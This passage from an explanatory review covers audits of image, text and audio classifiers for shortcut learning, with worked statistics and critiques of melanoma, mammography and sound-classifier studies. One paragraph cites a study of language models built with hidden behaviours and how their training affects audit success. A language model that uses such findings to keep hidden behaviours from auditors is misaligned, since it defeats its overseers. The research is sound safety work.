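| Positive control | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Null classifier | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Water ranks first in both, so the ranking rule would accept both, but their margins differ greatly. In the real data, all eight pigment-network controls, all eight vascular controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls had larger margins than every null classifier. Three of those pigmentation controls responded by less than one logit, but their logits varied so little that their margins were still 0.63 to 0.99.

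All four controls for regression structures passed the ranking rule, but their margins were between −0.06 and 0.04, so another input moved them about as much as their own input did. Rahman and colleagues chose the margin after seeing the results, so it needs a new test, but it's clearly a better measure than rank alone.

### What the melanoma classifiers respond to

The researchers first audited six melanoma classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, then six trained on another collection, HAM10000. The table shows the average effects from the two realistic starting points. The last two columns divide each effect by the spread of the classifier's logits:

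| Input | Effect on logit, ISIC 2020 | Effect on logit, HAM10000 | Standardised effect, ISIC 2020 | 95th percentile of null classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 | +4.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Regression structures | +2.17 | +0.53 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Vascular structures | +0.29 | −1.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The result for pigmentation is the best supported. The pigmentation input raised the melanoma logit by an average of 3.12 across the ISIC 2020 classifiers, and raised it in all 15 of them, including nine added later with new random seeds. It also raised the logit in all six HAM10000 classifiers. The result for regression structures did not replicate on HAM10000, and the controls for that concept were the weakest. The pigment-network input had almost no effect on the ISIC 2020 classifiers.

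However, 11 of the 18 null classifiers also responded more to pigmentation than to the other three inputs. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of a dependence, and the size of the effect matters more. The melanoma classifiers' standardised effect was about four times the null average of 0.23, but only slightly above the null 95th percentile. With 18 null classifiers, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(18+1) = 0.053$, so even a perfect separation could not have been significant at the usual 5% level. Reaching 5% would require at least 19 null classifiers, and reaching 1% would require at least 99.

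The pigmentation input also raised the veil reading more than the pigmentation reading, so the classifiers could have been responding to veils. To check, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the change in the logit from the changes in the seven concept readings and in colour. The model attributed only 3–18% of the pigmentation effect to the veil, and larger shares to pigmentation and to colour. In the 31 sequences where pigmentation rose more than any other concept, the logit still rose by about 2.

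This makes the veil an unlikely explanation, but the linear model explained only 10–29% of the variation in the logits. Most of the response was not a linear function of the concept readings and average colour. The safest conclusion is that these classifiers respond to whatever the pigmentation input changes, which includes dark blotches, colour and probably other unnamed features.

### How much evidence is twelve out of twelve?

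The four controls for a concept share the same pairs of photographs and differ only in their random seed or architecture. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the concept the proper unit, so 12 out of 12 should be counted as three out of three. A method that works for only 37% of concepts would still pass three out of three about 5% of the time. If the 12 controls were independent, a method would have to work on 78% of controls to have the same chance of passing all 12. The three concepts were also among the four whose inputs had already worked best, so they are weak evidence of how the audit would do on a new one.

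The labels are another weak point, because the second model learned from the same expert-labelled images as the first and the two may share mistakes. The researchers tested the second model on 200 photographs from another hospital, labelled by experts there. When shown one photograph with an atypical pigment network and one with a typical network, the model gave the atypical one the higher reading only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experts had not scored vascular structures or pigmentation. None of the three concepts that passed both rounds therefore has good support from outside labels.

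No dermatologist examined the generated pictures either. Such a check can be small. For *UNMASK* (2026), a system that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, one reviewer read 100 edited texts and judged that 94 kept their correct label and 98 no longer contained the feature that was meant to be removed. A similar check on 100 skin pictures would show whether the "vascular" input adds anything a doctor would call a blood vessel.

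Finally, the researchers wrote the rules for matched controls only after the first rule had failed. They fixed each new rule before the run that tested it, and for the later rules they printed a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone edits the text. But a fingerprint can't prove when they wrote a rule, and they registered none of the rules with an outside body. They did publish the first rule's failure and every later version.

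### What a pass allows the group to conclude

Suppose the group's audit passes matched controls for open water and then finds that water has a large standardised effect on the coot logit, well above the effect in its null classifiers. The group then has good evidence that the classifier depends on something the water input changes. If that input also adds reeds or turns the picture blue, the classifier could depend on the reeds or the colour instead of the water.

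A small effect is harder to interpret. All eight vascular controls passed by clear margins, yet the vascular input raised the logit of the first six ISIC 2020 melanoma classifiers by only 0.29. The linear model suggests that these classifiers respond to blood vessels by 0.40 to 1.25 logits, but that the input also weakened other concepts, which hid much of this response. The controls didn't reveal the problem because they were trained on pairs in which only the vascular structures differed much.

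The same limitation explains how two methods with perfect scores can disagree. On the melanoma classifiers, the linear fit on real photographs ranked vascular structures first and gave regression structures a negative weight. The audit with generated pictures ranked pigmentation first and found a positive effect for regression structures. Both methods identified all 16 matched controls correctly, so we can't use the controls to decide which method to believe about a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, where concepts occur together.

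A control is also an extreme case, because it learned only the concept. Suppose the group thinks there is a 30% chance that its classifier relies on water, and its audit flags 90% of water controls and 5% of null classifiers. A positive result would raise the chance to 89%, and a negative one would lower it to 4%. But if the audit detects only half of the classifiers that rely partly on water and partly on the bill, a negative result would lower the chance only to 18%.

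Controls with different degrees of dependence would show how much the audit misses. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes such a design for classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained classifiers with several levels of a planted bias linked to the view from which the X-ray was taken, then changed the view in generated copies to see how the predictions responded. To test whether training on generated images reduces the bias, they audited with a separate generator, so that a classifier could not do well merely because it was familiar with the first generator's images.

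How a model acquired its dependence can also affect whether an audit finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and found that audit success varied greatly with the training method. Models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. A shortcut that a classifier learns by itself from thousands of lake photographs may be harder to detect than one that researchers plant, but most of the evidence so far concerns planted shortcuts. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which describes an audit method for classifiers that combine images and text, acknowledges this limitation in its own results.

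The group can get closer to its real case by training classifiers on its own photographs of coots and moorhens, varying how strongly species and background are correlated. In one training set, all the coots would be on water and all the moorhens on grass. In the second set, this would be true of 80% of each species, and in the third, 50%. The group could then measure each classifier's true reliance on water using real photographs of coots on lawns and moorhens on lakes, and check whether the audit ranks the classifiers in the same order.

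## What have these audits found in medicine, text and sound?

The conservation group knows that the coots in its photographs nearly always float on open water, but that doesn't settle whether the classifier uses the water. Audits of realistic classifiers have the same problem, and some of them measure the data much better than they measure the model.

### Skin lesions and the skin around them

Melanoma, a deadly skin cancer, can look like a harmless mole. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish the two. The paper later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, came from smartphone apps. The others were an academic classifier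 called ModelDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model called DeepDerm, and a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition.

For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to turn a photograph into two versions, one the classifier labels benign and one it labels malignant. The training rewarded images that looked real, got the requested score and stayed close to the original. Two dermatologists then compared the versions without knowing the labels or the classifier involved. They picked the version that looked more like a melanoma and described every difference in their own words, so nobody had to supply a list of concepts.

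Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It nearly always pushed the prediction towards melanoma, and dermatologists also interpret it as a sign of melanoma. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images (taken through a magnifying instrument), a type of image its training data did not include.

The surrounding skin also affected predictions, but in different ways for different classifiers. Brown spots on it pushed some towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". More textured skin pushed Scanoma and ModelDerm towards "benign" but was rarely identified as a factor for the others. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant.

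The researchers could check the last of these directly, because software can change a picture's colour and nothing else. They shifted the colours of 20,260 real images, and the predictions moved in the directions that the dermatologists' notes implied, which is good evidence about the models themselves. No tool could reliably add or remove only hair or only an irregular pigment network, so the other findings depend on the generators. How many pairs show a difference is also a poor guide to how strongly that difference affects the prediction, because the count depends partly on how easy the difference is to see.

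In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently shifted predictions towards "malignant". DeGrave and colleagues can't tell whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to lighting, because the generators may not separate the two. Either would be worrying for patients with dark skin, since camera makers often tune colours for light skin.

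The audit provides much less evidence about why the classifiers behave this way. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, which would lead a classifier to associate hair with melanoma. This is a guess about the data, and it can't be the full explanation, because hair in dermoscopic images typically pushed predictions towards "benign".

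### Coloured patches beside benign moles

The data are much clearer for one shortcut in skin images. In the ISIC archive's SONIC collection, doctors photographed benign lesions with coloured patches in view, so a classifier could learn to associate the patches with benign lesions.

In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tested whether automatically generated concepts would reveal the patches. They used a model to write 16 descriptions of each photograph in a set of unlabelled nature photographs. CLIP scored how much better each description fitted its own photograph than the others, and they trained the model to write descriptions like the high-scoring ones. When they ran it on 29,967 skin images, it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although they had given it no information about patches.

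They then used these concepts to clean the training data:

1. Group similar phrases, and rank the groups by how well they separate SONIC images from the rest.
2. Keep the top ten groups, and flag every training image that matches one of them strongly enough.
3. Remove the 6,463 flagged images and retrain the classifier.

When a patch was pasted onto malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised correctly, 74.9% of these predictions changed to "benign" before the cleaning and 59.9% afterwards.

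The first figure is strong evidence that the original classifier relied on patches. The improvement is harder to interpret. SONIC contains only benign lesions, and 95.5% of the flagged images came from it, so the cleaning removed about 6,200 benign examples. That alone could make a classifier more likely to predict "malignant", with or without a patch. Removing the same number of benign images without patches would have been a useful control. The filter also missed about a sixth of the SONIC images, or roughly 1,200, which may help explain why a patch still fools the classifier more than half the time.

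The model generated the phrases by itself, but the researchers used their knowledge of SONIC to choose which ones to act on. An auditor who didn't know about the patches would have had to notice "green circular patch" in a long list and find it suspicious. The researchers audited a simple linear classifier that they had built on the concepts, not a medical product, and they report no check by a dermatologist.

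Similar problems occur in products. Rahman and colleagues cite a certified melanoma network that correctly cleared 84.1% of harmless lesions, but only 45.8% when there was surgical ink on the skin.

### Naming neurons in mammography models

The mammography studies compare models by labelling their neurons with terms, much as the CAN tool does for everyday photographs. For *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) worked with two radiologists to compile a list of 763 terms. Of these, 369 concern mammography, and the rest are ordinary words for things like materials and colours. They matched the terms to neurons using Mammo-CLIP instead of CLIP. Mammo-CLIP is a similar model trained on mammograms and radiology reports.

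Mammo-CLIP's image encoder matched far more mammography terms than the same network trained only on ImageNet, whose terms included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". The main comparison changed both the network and the encoders used to name its neurons, so it doesn't clearly show a benefit of medical training. The researchers named the ImageNet network's neurons using that network and a separate text encoder, and they describe no joint training of the two. Without joint training, there is little reason to expect an image and a fitting term to have similar embeddings.

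A Norwegian team has since applied the method to its own mammogram classifier, a ResNet101 trained on images without reports. Its neurons matched the terms less closely than Mammo-CLIP's did, and terms unrelated to mammography were more common. The team suggests that classifiers trained only on images may give clinicians less interpretable explanations. But the method uses Mammo-CLIP to choose the names, which gives Mammo-CLIP's own neurons an advantage. A ResNet neuron could respond to a pattern that any radiologist would recognise and still get a poor match because Mammo-CLIP represents that pattern badly. Radiologists would have to look at the images behind both sets of names to determine whether the ResNet's neurons are less interpretable. The team also did not measure the classifier's accuracy on the mammograms it used, so the names can't be linked to performance.

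A small check in the earlier study shows why an expert should check such names. The five best-matching terms for one neuron all contained the word "calcification", and its top images did show calcium deposits. A radiologist confirmed three of the terms. The images did not show the fourth, "secretory calcification". The fifth, "stable calcification", describes a deposit that hasn't changed over time, which nobody can see in a single image. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the match sometimes depends on the keyword alone.

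This also casts doubt on another result. After further training to detect suspicious calcifications, the encoder matched more terms for benign ones, such as "eggshell calcification", and no longer matched "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer. The encoder may have changed in a clinically important way, or the matches may only have shifted among terms that share the same keyword.

Even a correct name for a neuron doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on it. *Exploring Concept-Based Explainability in Breast Cancer Classification* (2024) addresses this more directly by looking for the learned concepts that most influence a mammogram classifier's decisions. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on Mammo-CLIP's features to find units associated with masses and suspicious calcifications. This avoids having to give every neuron a single name.

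### Shortcuts written as small programs

Text has an advantage over images here, because a program can check exactly whether a word is present. *UNMASK* uses this to keep the question about the data apart from the question about the model. Its main test case is a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The procedure has four steps:

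1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. The code runs on 5,000 examples. A pattern survives if it is associated with a label in one part of them and again in the other.
3. The surviving patterns get a first test on the classifier. For a pattern linked to contradiction, the test looks at sentence pairs that have the pattern but don't contradict each other, and checks whether the classifier calls them contradictions unusually often.
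4. A language model edits the text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly, the classifier depends on the pattern.

The first two steps reduced 625 proposals to ten. The last two confirmed nine of the ten for BERT, a widely used language model, and six for its successor RoBERTa. Here are four of them. An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of the label are ten times as high when the pattern is present:

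| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio in the data | Average fall in probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both |
| A negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

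The strongest association in the data did not pass the test in either model. *UNMASK* treats this as proof that a correlation in the data need not affect the model. That is true in general, but the average fall for this pattern was almost as large as for negation, which did pass. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

The same doubt arises for film reviews, where the procedure tested 13 patterns made of words such as "stupid" and "superb" and found that BERT depended on none of them. The edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so a classifier that relies heavily on negative words would give the same answer if an edit replaced "stupid" with "awful". The result shows that BERT doesn't need those particular words when others express the same opinion. The paper goes further and describes the patterns as correlations that the models have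 learned to ignore.

In tests on toxic comments, removing words for racial, ethnic or religious groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. These figures are upper limits on the effect of those words, because each edit removed all the confirmed patterns in a comment at once, and these could include insults. Removing insults such as "idiot", which were also among the confirmed patterns, lowered the probability by 67 points. Insults are arguably part of what "toxic" means, so a person still has to judge which patterns are shortcuts. One reviewer checked a sample of the edited texts, but the paper describes no review of the shortcuts by moderators or by members of the groups concerned.

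Retraining supports the findings about group names. The developers used the patterns to balance the training examples and retrained BERT's last layer. They then measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups. The lowest of these accuracies rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about what earlier researchers achieved with groups labelled by hand.

### Captioning the decisive moments of a recording

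In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for shortcuts in classifiers of five sounds: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. They paired each sound with one that often accompanies it in real recordings, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the target sound occurred with the accompanying sound and another on clips without the accompanying sound.

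To explain a classifier, they cut each clip into tenth-of-a-second pieces and silenced different combinations to estimate how much each piece mattered to the classifier, much as Mollapour and colleagues blacked out regions of retinal photographs. They kept the most important pieces, roughly a tenth of the clip, silenced the rest, and had six audio-language models describe what remained. A language model then used the descriptions of 30 clips per class to list five concepts that recurred in that class but not in the others. They counted a concept only if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

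The table shows the classifiers trained with the companion sound. Recall here is the average of two shares, the target clips recognised and the other clips correctly rejected:

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without it | Concept found for the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
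| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four falls are statistically significant, so Bolaños and colleagues conclude that those four classifiers learned shortcuts and that the method clearly identified three of them. The case for liquids is convincing because a classifier trained without speech scored 0.829 on the clips without speech, so those clips aren't unusually hard. The case for birds is weaker because the classifier trained without wind also did worse on the clips without wind, scoring 0.762 instead of 0.845. About half the fall in the table may therefore have a cause other than a learned shortcut.

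One of the six audio models, Audio Flamingo Next, named the wind, but the rule that three models must agree discarded its answer. The rule is meant to filter out mistakes, but some still got through, such as "explosion" for applause.

The concepts describe the sounds in the decisive moments, which aren't always the sounds the classifier responds to. If laughter and applause overlap, a piece that is decisive because of its applause will also contain laughter. A fair test needs a classifier that ignores an accompanying sound present in the clips. The dog classifier is the only such case, and even there the audio models may have failed to detect a quiet clock.

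The researchers intend the concepts for people to review, but they report no test with listeners. Some of the concepts would puzzle a reviewer. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method listed "beep" and "crowd noise". Half of the 30 clips had music-related labels, and a short piece of music can sound like a beep when surrounded by silence. Crowd-related labels applied to 21 of the clips. The researchers count this as a strength because the method can reveal shortcuts they hadn't planned, but they did not test whether the classifier uses the crowd. Comparing its recall on applause with and without a crowd, as they did for laughter, would test this.

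## How many classes should an audit examine?

The conservation group has concentrated on coots and moorhens, but its classifier recognises two hundred species and may use shortcuts for any of them. If it recognises herons by the reeds around them, even a thorough audit of coots and moorhens would miss this. A quick check of all two hundred species might flag the herons, but also many species that the classifier recognises without shortcuts. The group can't audit every species thoroughly, so it has to decide how to spread its effort.

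### What each extra class costs

Every class needs its own photographs. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 60 out of 60 coots on lawns. If it fails on a share $p$ of all such photographs, the chance of seeing no failures among $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still 5% is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a network makes no errors on 60 photographs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 4.9%, or about one in twenty. Ruling out failure rates above 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 photographs with no errors. The photographs also have to be independent, because 60 pictures of one coot on one lawn give little more evidence than a single picture.

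Testing two hundred species with sixty photographs each requires 12,000 pictures of birds in unusual places. Even then, some species would show no failures by luck. If the true failure rate were 5% for every species, about nine of the two hundred would.

The number of tests grows too. An audit of ImageNet's thousand classes with ten concepts each involves 10,000 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, it would produce about 500 false alarms if the model depended on none of the concepts. An audit of three classes would produce 1.5 on average. Comparing every pair of classes would require even more tests, because a thousand classes form 499,500 pairs. Visser and colleagues tested 202 of them.

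Searching combinations of concepts takes a lot of computing time. A list of 150 concepts contains 11,175 pairs, and Canizales and colleagues allowed up to ten hours for each search on one group of images. At that limit, running one search for each of a thousand classes would take one machine over a year. People are even slower. Ramaswamy and colleagues advised showing a reader at most 32 concepts, but a thousand classes with ten concepts each would produce 10,000.

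### Correcting for thousands of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. A concept's p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the concept had no effect, must then be below 0.0017 for 30 tests and below 0.000005 for 10,000.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the concepts an audit reports. *Max-Rank* (2023), a paper on multiple testing, considers this appropriate when a limited proportion of false positives is an acceptable price for more discoveries. That describes a broad search fairly well. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

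$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and reports that concept and all those before it. Here are six invented tests:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0167 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0250 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0333 | 0.0083 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0417 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0083 |

Without a correction, the audit would report five concepts. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four and Bonferroni two.

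Even a careful audit may be unable to meet a strict significance limit. An audit that relied on null classifiers, as the melanoma audit did, would need at least 599 of them to pass a Bonferroni limit for 30 tests, and at least 199,999 for 10,000 tests.

Researchers have adapted these corrections to concepts in several ways. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) draws random directions in activation space and screens them much as geneticists screen genes for links to a disease. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) limits the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the concepts that keep their correlations but carry no extra information about the class. A concept must score higher than its copy to count as important.

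Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, treat each test as a series of bets against the claim that the prediction is independent of the concept. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each bet

$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the fraction staked and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. If the claim is true, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the test can stop and reject the claim as soon as it does. Winning 20% on every bet would take 17 bets. Strong dependences therefore use up few images and leave more for the doubtful ones.

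Teneggi and Sulam keep their lists to about 20 concepts, which the user chooses. A short list takes less attention to read and makes it easier to estimate how the concepts occur together. They need this estimate for one of their tests, which checks whether a concept still matters once the others are known. For example, "stick" may be related to the prediction "dog" only because sticks appear in pictures with tails and paws.

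Correcting the significance threshold cannot fix a biased measurement. If the group's water vector partly encodes coots, the result can be significant even at the strictest threshold, and adding photographs will only make the p-value smaller.

### Choosing the classes

An audit of a few classes leaves time to run matched controls, test concepts as specific as the colour of a bill, and have specialists look at the pictures. Rahman and colleagues examined their veil control closely enough to find that it had learned the wrong thing. Someone checking a thousand classes would probably have recorded a failed test and moved on.

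Narrow audits are weak evidence of how common a problem is, because researchers often pick classes that look interesting. For example, finding that a network associates barbells with the hands lifting them doesn't let us estimate how many of the other 999 classes have a similar problem.

Auditing a random sample of species gives an estimate of how common shortcuts are, but the estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. If a quarter of the group's species had a shortcut, a random sample of three would include none of them 42% of the time. If the group audited 30 random species and found shortcuts in six, it would estimate that 20% of its species had one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8–39%.

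Risk-based selection picks the classes where a mistake would do the most harm. The group might choose threatened species whose counts determine whether a wetland gets protection, just as a hospital would choose melanoma over harmless freckles. The results wouldn't apply to the remaining species.

Auditors can also choose classes that the model tends to confuse, as Kondapaneni and colleagues did when they ran RDX on groups of two to four classes. This is useful for studying why a model chose one class over another, but it is a poor way to find shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on the test photographs reduces confusion. A classifier that separates coots from moorhens by the background might rarely mix them up, so auditors might never select that pair.

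The group could reasonably combine these methods, as long as it reports the randomly chosen species separately, because only those species support an estimate for the whole classifier.

### Searches that cover every class

The strongest argument for breadth is that large searches have found shortcuts nobody was looking for. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all thousand ImageNet classes for features that can trigger a class's prediction even when the object is absent. For each class, they did the following:

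1. Multiply each activation of each training photograph by the class's weight for it, so that the results add up to the logit, apart from the fixed offset.
2. Find the main directions in which these weighted activations vary within the class. Each direction, or component, adds a known amount to the logit.
3. For each of the top 128 components, start from a grey image and alter it to strengthen the component. Keep the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class.
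4. Show a person the ten generated images, each with five training photographs and heatmaps. The person marks a component as spurious if these consistently show something other than the object.

The third step requires a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. With an ordinary network, the generated images would look like noise.

Labelling took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. They included bird feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". The researchers then found real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four different networks classified as hummingbirds, an error that ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed. Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, and the networks still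 classified them as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

An earlier search, which produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, reported more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes. It examined the five most influential neurons per class and used looser criteria, so the totals aren't comparable. It missed the bird feeder, apparently because the top neurons for "hummingbird" all responded to similar pictures.

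The search by Neuhaus and colleagues misses features that are equally strong in every photograph of a class, because its components describe how photographs differ from the class average. This makes the water that surrounds nearly every coot harder to find than a feeder that appears in only some hummingbird pictures. The person labelling the components also spent only about 4.5 seconds on each. With three classes, the same 13 hours would allow over four hours per class.

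Kang, Anzaku and colleagues automated more of the search in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025). They removed one patch of an image at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the right class fell. Then they divided the largest fall outside the box drawn around the object by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch was outside the box. This took about 23 million runs for three networks and almost 39,000 images, with 196 patches per image.

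Among correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest average ratios in all three networks. Kang and colleagues then looked at several hundred high-scoring images. Some objects were so small that they filled a single patch. In other images the box was wrong, such as one for "rapeseed" that surrounded only a few plants in a whole field. A high ratio is therefore a reason to look at a class, but not yet evidence of a shortcut. An advantage of this method for the coots is that water lies mostly outside the box, even if it appears in every photograph.

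Statistics can also be used to flag components automatically. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 components on several CLIP models. They flagged components that strongly affected a prediction but did not match any expected name well, and found hundreds of surprising ones, linked to causes such as ambiguous words and text in the pictures. They also proposed flagging a component when its effect on one image is more than three standard deviations above its average. This rule assumes roughly normal data, but their autoencoders activate only 64 components per image, so most components have no effect on most images. Suppose a component has an effect of 1 on 1% of images and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1, so the rule would flag it every time it was active.

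### Reading shortcuts from concept circuits

A concept circuit is a map of how a network's concepts influence one another from layer to layer. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, extract such maps from vision transformers with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a sparse dictionary that learns to imitate part of the network's computation. At each layer it turns the input into a few active concepts, then uses these and the concepts from earlier layers to predict the layer's output. The strength of the link from concept $s$ to a later concept $t$ is

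$$w_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{l} d_{s,l}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

where $d_{s,l}$ is the vector that $s$ adds at layer $l$, $e_t$ is the vector that detects $t$, and the sum covers the layers between them. These vectors are fixed after training, so the links don't depend on any particular image.

To look for shortcuts, Chen and colleagues first find the concept that most influences a class's logit. They then compare the strength of each link from another concept to this one with how often the two are active together in pictures of the class from three datasets. A strong link to a concept that rarely appears with the class suggests a shortcut. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, they found that graffiti was a shortcut for "freight car" and bird feeders were one for "hummingbird", as Neuhaus and colleagues had also found.

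They tested the maps on 50 random ImageNet classes by replacing the ten most strongly linked concepts with their average values. For this test, they multiplied each link's strength by how often its two concepts are active together:

| Network | Original accuracy | After replacing random concepts | After replacing strongly linked concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
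| Supervised transformer | 70% | 66% | 44% |

The strongly linked concepts clearly matter to the predictions, but the test doesn't measure how many of the flagged concepts are shortcuts. The two examples were already known, so they show that the method can recover a shortcut, but not how often it raises a false alarm. Chen and colleagues warn that the unadjusted links can be strong between barely related concepts that rarely occur together, so a search for strong links and rare co-occurrence could easily pick up such pairs.

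The method would also work poorly for the coots. It treats a strongly linked concept as a genuine cause of the prediction if the concept often accompanies the class, so it would probably classify open water as legitimate evidence. Combining several datasets helps only if some of them include coots away from water.

Circuits have worked well when the shortcut was known. Chen and colleagues took a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds and switched off the concepts specific to one kind of background. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%.

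### Agents that propose and test attributes

Some recent systems let a language model design the experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called SAIA. It suggests an attribute that a vision model may depend on, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, and revises it based on the scores. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new pictures with and without the attribute. If the scores don't differ enough, it starts another round, up to a maximum of ten. Most runs took two to four rounds.

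SAIA was tested on 130 artificial models, each of which combined an object detector with a planted dependence. For example, a bird detector might give lower scores away from beaches. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents that did not check their own conclusions. When the planted dependence was strong, a language model judge rated SAIA's description closer to the truth about 60% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

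Ten further models depended on two attributes. SAIA found both in 80% of cases when the model required both at once, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. There were only five models of each kind. Still, if the group's classifier accepts either a white bill or open water, an agent might report the bill and miss the water.

On real models, SAIA found that CLIP associates teachers with classrooms and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues point out that the language model's prior assumptions can cause confirmation bias, and that generated images of rare objects may be poor. Repeated rounds are another source of error. If a wrong idea tested in each round had a 5% chance of passing, and the rounds were independent, at least one would pass within ten rounds about 40% of the time.

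Agents may also remember published answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain parts of language models that other researchers had already analysed. It matched the human explanations fairly well, but the language model behind it showed signs of having memorised at least one of the studies, and could guess others from superficial clues. Similarly, an agent that connects hummingbirds with feeders may have read about the connection. The human explanations in the study were also not always right. One part that researchers had described as attending to the previous word attended most strongly to that word in only 42% of cases.

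Giving the agent more freedom did not consistently help. A language model that received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well as the agent, which averaged 14 tool calls per part. Newer language models have since surpassed those used in both studies, so current agents may do better, but they would still need a test that their search has not influenced.

### A broad search, then a fresh test

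The group can get much of the benefit of both approaches by checking all its species quickly and then testing the most suspicious ones thoroughly. The second stage needs new photographs because the first tends to select species that had more failures than usual by chance. Suppose the classifier fails on 10% of photographs for every species, and the group checks 20 photographs of each. About two of the two hundred species will show six or more failures, a rate of at least 30%. On new photographs, the failure rate for both would probably return to about 10%.

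A two-stage audit could work like this:

1. Search all two hundred species using photographs the group already has.
2. Choose about ten species, including the most suspicious, the most threatened and a few at random.
3. Write down the concept to test for each species, the expected direction, the smallest effect that matters, the number of photographs and the correction for multiple tests.
4. Collect photographs from other places and photographers, without looking at the classifier's output.
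5. Run each test once and report every result.

The table shows what the second stage achieves for 10,000 concepts, assuming that 300 are real shortcuts and that each test detects 80% of them:

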